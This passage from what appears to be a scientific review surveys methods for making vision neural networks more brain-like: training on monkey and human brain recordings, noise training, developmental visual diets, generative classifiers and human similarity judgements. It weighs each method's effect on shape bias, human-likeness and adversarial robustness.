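A network can also learn directly from brain recordings. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. They then adjusted all of a network's weights to make its late-stage activity more like the recordings while it continued to recognise objects. Different training settings made networks resemble IT to different degrees, which the researchers measured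 on animals whose recordings were left out of training. The more similar a network was to IT, the better it matched human behaviour and the more robust it was to adversarial attacks.

These improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object absent from the IT training images. The network may have learned how IT represents certain objects without learning a general way to process images. Adversarial training seems to generalise more widely, at least in one respect, because representation inversion in robust networks also worked for categories outside the training set. Training on more IT recordings might reduce this difference.

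Any extra training target can affect a network, whether or not it contains information about the brain. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) point out that earlier studies fitted early layers to V1 recordings and got comparable benefits from random noise with similar statistics. In their own experiment, they fitted three stages of a small network to macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT, using three different measures of agreement. Out of 19 kinds of image corruption, the network improved on four with the first measure, two with the second and none with the third. Randomising the recordings did not change the results with the second measure, so its gains can't have come from information about particular images. The study did not include adversarial attacks.

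Shao, Ma and colleagues used better controls in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). They trained seven models on fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, each to predict the responses of one brain region. These models could then predict a region's response to any ImageNet photograph. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to name the object in each photograph and, through a second output, to reproduce the pattern of activity predicted for one region.

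All seven guided networks withstood attacks better than the controls. The gains were smallest with V1 and V2, larger with V4, and largest with TO, a region further along the visual system. The ordering was the same under AutoAttack and under attacks on an image-captioning system built on the networks' features. Guidance didn't help when it came from a model with random weights, or when the correct model supplied the response to the wrong photograph.

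The guided networks also made more shape choices, especially those guided by later regions. For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, which makes a network's output change more smoothly. These networks were about as smooth, but relied less on shape than the networks guided by later regions.

This is the best evidence here that making a network more brain-like can cause robustness, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images, which hides any loss of ordinary accuracy. Second, the controls used either meaningless responses or responses to the wrong image. Later brain regions group images by category more than V1 does, so their responses may simply be better training signals for a classifier. Guiding a network with the late features of another good classifier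 would show how much of the benefit depends on brain data.

### Frequency preferences don't explain the gain

Guided networks might be robust only because they ignore fine detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this by computing adversarial changes for each guided network and measuring their spatial frequencies. Adversarial changes of limited size will concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

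| Cycles across the image | Correlation between sensitivity and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These are rank correlations across seven guided networks and three controls. Earlier work had identified the band from 28 to 56 cycles as the one people need to recognise objects, and called it the "human channel". The correlation of 0.98 makes this band look like the obvious explanation for robustness.

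The researchers then trained new networks to prefer particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band intact and randomly shifted the striped patterns in all the others, which destroys the shapes in those bands without changing the bands' strength. Preferring the human channel made networks less robust, especially when the preference was stronger. Preferring low frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it changed the networks' sensitivities far more than brain guidance had. Combining the two preferences also reduced robustness. Few of these networks became noticeably more similar to human fMRI responses, and none came close to the guided networks.

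A near-perfect correlation between a network property and robustness can therefore disappear when someone changes the property directly. The correlations between robustness and V1 predictivity also come from comparing existing networks, so they call for caution too. The human channel remains puzzling because the blur that made CLIP's errors most human-like removes at least 85% of the contrast in that channel's band.

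Shao and colleagues suggest that the important change is in how the network arranges images internally. If pictures of llamas lie close together and far from pictures of lizards, a small change to a picture can't easily move it into the other category. A preference for certain frequencies could then be a by-product of this arrangement. They cite earlier findings that guided networks have more compact and separable categories, but the 2026 experiments didn't manipulate the arrangement, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

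### Alignment scores across many networks

Across existing networks, similarity to the brain is only weakly related to robustness, although one would expect a closer relationship if brain-likeness generally made networks robust. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score platform, using AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 brightness level. Average scores on neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average behavioural scores explained 7% at the smallest budget and were not significantly related to robustness at the other two.

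Results differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Robustness correlated positively with the ability to predict V1 and V2 responses to images of natural textures. It also correlated positively with accuracy on cue-conflict images, shape bias, and how often a network named the shape in those images. Many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. Adversarial training had the same mixed effect on Berrios and Deza's transformer.

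Picking the highest of 106 correlations exaggerates their strength, but earlier experiments had already linked robustness to V1 predictivity and shape bias. The V1 result may not be independent evidence, because the recordings appear to be the ones Dapello and colleagues used in 2020. A network's general "alignment" is a poor guide to its robustness, since different benchmarks measure largely different things.

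### Training on noisy images

People recognise objects through rain, fog and poor light, but networks are usually trained on clear photographs. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, tested whether this difference matters. They showed objects hidden in one of two kinds of noise to 20 people and eight standard networks. The first kind changes every pixel independently, like television static. The second forms cloudy blotches with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph.

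People tolerated more static than cloudy noise, and the reverse was true of the networks. In static, people needed the object to make up about 26% of the signal to reach 50% accuracy, while the networks needed about 54%.

The researchers then trained VGG-19 on clean and noisy photographs from the 16 test categories. It became better than all 20 people at recognising objects in both kinds of noise, and now tolerated static better than cloudy noise, as people do. It also better predicted which pictures people would find hard. When 800 pictures gradually emerged from static, the noise level at which people recognised each one correlated at 0.53 with the trained network's threshold and at 0.24 with a standard network's. Both were far below the correlation of 0.94 between the thresholds of two groups of people. The trained network also matched human fMRI responses more closely than the standard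 network did.

Noise training probably doesn't bring much adversarial robustness. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with noise and altered textures. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 52.6%, compared with 38.8% for the standard network, but its accuracy under adversarial attack was only about one percentage point higher. The noise and the network differed from those in Jang and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the result suggests that a network can become more like people in noisy conditions without resisting adversarial attacks.

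People may acquire their own tolerance of noise in a similar way. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained people to recognise either animals or inanimate objects in visual noise. The participants improved on new pictures of the kind they had practised, but not of the other kind. Standard networks given the same training improved on both. When the networks first had some experience with moderate noise, further training improved only the practised categories, as in people. This fits the idea that adults have already learned the general part of the skill from everyday experience, although it doesn't rule out an inborn contribution.

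A 2026 review by Tong and Jang, *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, argues for studying difficult viewing conditions. Networks may be nearing the limit of how well brain responses to clear photographs can be predicted, but they still differ greatly from people when images are noisy, blurred or occluded.

### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered training images to follow this development from birth to age 25. Each pass through the training set represented one, two or four months of life. Early images were blurred and nearly grey, and they became sharper and more colourful as the simulated child grew older.

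To imitate weak contrast vision, they split each image into its spatial frequencies and removed every component whose power fell below

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here P_max is the power of the strongest component, C_t is people's contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are constants. If β is 0.0001 and C_t is 0 at birth, a simulated newborn misses any component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power. The threshold falls to zero when C_t reaches 1. Unlike a blur, this step can keep fine patterns that are strong enough.

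A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while a version trained on a mild form of the diet had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. The strongest form raised shape bias to 0.90 but lowered accuracy. Showing the degraded images in random order produced a lower shape bias than showing them in order of age, so the benefit doesn't come only from more varied training images.

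Contrast had the largest effect. In a version of the experiment where the full diet gave a shape bias of 0.85, the contrast step alone gave 0.73 and blur alone gave 0.41. Blurring images during training therefore seems to raise shape bias much less than blurring the *test* images, which had raised a standard network's score to 0.80.

The networks also improved on a harder test of shape, in which parts of a scene, such as clouds or buildings, formed the outline of a cat or a bottle. The most strongly treated network identified the hidden shape in 36% of these pictures, compared with 9% for a standard ResNet-50. A network trained on images with altered textures scored only 14%, although such networks have a high shape bias.

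The diet also made networks somewhat more robust. Accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, but the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of a brightness level. In Dapello and colleagues' 2020 experiment, attacks of almost exactly that size had barely affected the adversarially trained networks. In Lu and colleagues' own comparison, adversarial training worked well against attacks that use the network's gradients, while the diet generally did better on noise and other corruptions and took less than a quarter of the computation.

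### Generative classifiers and human similarity judgements

An image generator can also classify pictures. A typical method adds noise to a photograph, has the generator remove it using a caption such as "a photo of a bear", and repeats this with a caption for every other category. The caption that gives the smallest error in removing the noise becomes the answer. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested this approach on the 17 sets of unusual images that Geirhos and colleagues had used with people. The generator Imagen made mistakes more like people's than any other model in the comparison did, although nobody had trained it to classify. Stable Diffusion, another generator, was also closer to people than many models were, but clearly less close than Imagen.

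One interpretation is that learning what images look like produces more human-like decisions than learning to separate categories. Golan and colleagues' results on controversial digits support this, since a generative model predicted people's responses better than ordinary classifiers did. However, much of Imagen's advantage probably comes from shrinking the images, as Wolff and colleagues' results with CLIP suggest.

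Another method trains networks on people's judgements of which images are similar. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), later published in *Nature* (2025), did this in two steps because human judgements are expensive to collect. According to The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable*, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large image-and-text model to match a set of human judgements. That model then produced simulated human similarity scores for millions of images, which the researchers used to train other networks. After this training, the networks represented images of lizards as more similar to those of other animals and less similar to those of plants of the same colour.

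One of the networks predicted the judgements of 473 people better than people agreed with one another on average, which is possible because a model can follow the typical answer. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Nobody altered these photographs to fool a particular network, so although the set is often called "adversarial", the gain doesn't measure resistance to PGD or AutoAttack.

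| Method | Procedure | Human-likeness gained | Adversarial robustness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | Add static or cloudy noise to training photographs | Correlation with people's noise thresholds up from 0.24 to 0.53 | About 1 point in a related network |
| Blur during training | Start blurred and sharpen gradually | Shape bias up from 0.34 to 0.41 | Slight at best in related tests of low-frequency training |
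| Developmental diet | Improve blur, contrast and colour with simulated age | Shape bias up from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90 | PGD accuracy up from 11% to 39% at a quarter of a brightness level |
| Generative classifier | Choose the caption that best helps to remove noise | Error consistency of 0.31 with people, against 0.43 between people | No figure |
| Human similarity judgements | Learn from a model fitted to people's judgements | Agreement with people above their average agreement with one another | No figure for attacks; up to 9.5 points on naturally hard photographs |

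### When better classifiers become worse models of vision

For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain responses better. This is no longer true, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). Among the networks on Brain-Score, the best scores for IT rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, where the best-scoring networks explained around half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, the best scores fell. Separate recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural scenes showed a similar reversal.

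Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks have learned useful features that primates don't rely on, such as background textures or writing in the picture. They tested this using a game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. They then compared these markings with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, accounting for about 50% of the variance in their markings, and the match was much worse among more accurate networks.

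This favours adversarial training, but the test suits it unusually well because the network maps are smoothed input gradients, which follow edges in robust networks. The network at the turning point for IT on Brain-Score was a different, recurrent network with "VOne" in its name, after the simulated V1.

Robust networks are less accurate on clean images than standard networks. If the extra accuracy of standard networks comes partly from features that people don't use, losing it may make a network a better model of vision. But a robust network might also look more human-like than a highly accurate standard network only because it is less accurate. To rule this out, studies need to compare it with a standard network that has the same clean accuracy, as Zhang and Zhu did in their tests of shape and texture.

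There is also little reason to expect that larger adversarially trained networks with higher scores will keep becoming more human-like. Reznik and colleagues found that, among the robust classifiers they tested, the more robust ones agreed with people no better than the less robust ones. Linsley and colleagues prefer to train networks on data and goals closer to those of living animals. Their Harmonization method trains a network to classify images while matching people's maps of which regions are important. They report that this made the network's sensitivity to adversarial attacks more human-like and improved its match to IT. Qian and colleagues also cite evidence that robust networks may not use human-like features without such explicit alignment.

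### Adversarial training as one route among several

Adversarial training is not necessary for a good model of V1. The hand-built VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in V1 responses, more than any standard network and in the middle of the range for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training isn't necessary for a strong shape bias either, since the developmental diet produces a stronger one. It also seems poorly suited to producing human-like errors, because robust networks show no clear gain and CLIP and Imagen do better.

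The case for adversarial training is stronger when researchers use a network to make new images that drive neurons, change what people see or serve as metamers. Far less is known about how the alternatives perform on these tests. The metamers of the two altered AlexNets, one with less aliasing and one with a V1-like front end, suggest that making a model robust in one way doesn't bring every benefit of making it robust in another.

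A shared cause is still plausible. Brains and robust networks may respond weakly to patterns that photographs rarely contain, and brain guidance may teach a network to do the same without adversarial examples. One could test this by altering photographs for Gaziv and colleagues' nine-button task with two equally robust ResNet-18s, one brain-guided and one adversarially trained. If both sets of images changed people's answers equally often, the shared property would probably matter more than the training method. If the adversarially trained network's images changed answers much more often, adversarial training would have to contribute something beyond robustness.

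Even if networks and people share a property, the mechanisms behind it could differ. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* notes that adversarial training pushes a network to represent an altered image the same way as the original. In people, however, high-level visual cortex still responds to noise, though much more weakly than V1 does. The study argues that the brain is robust because it uses only a narrow band of frequencies for recognition. That may not work in networks, since Shao and colleagues found that training them to prefer such a band made them easier to attack.
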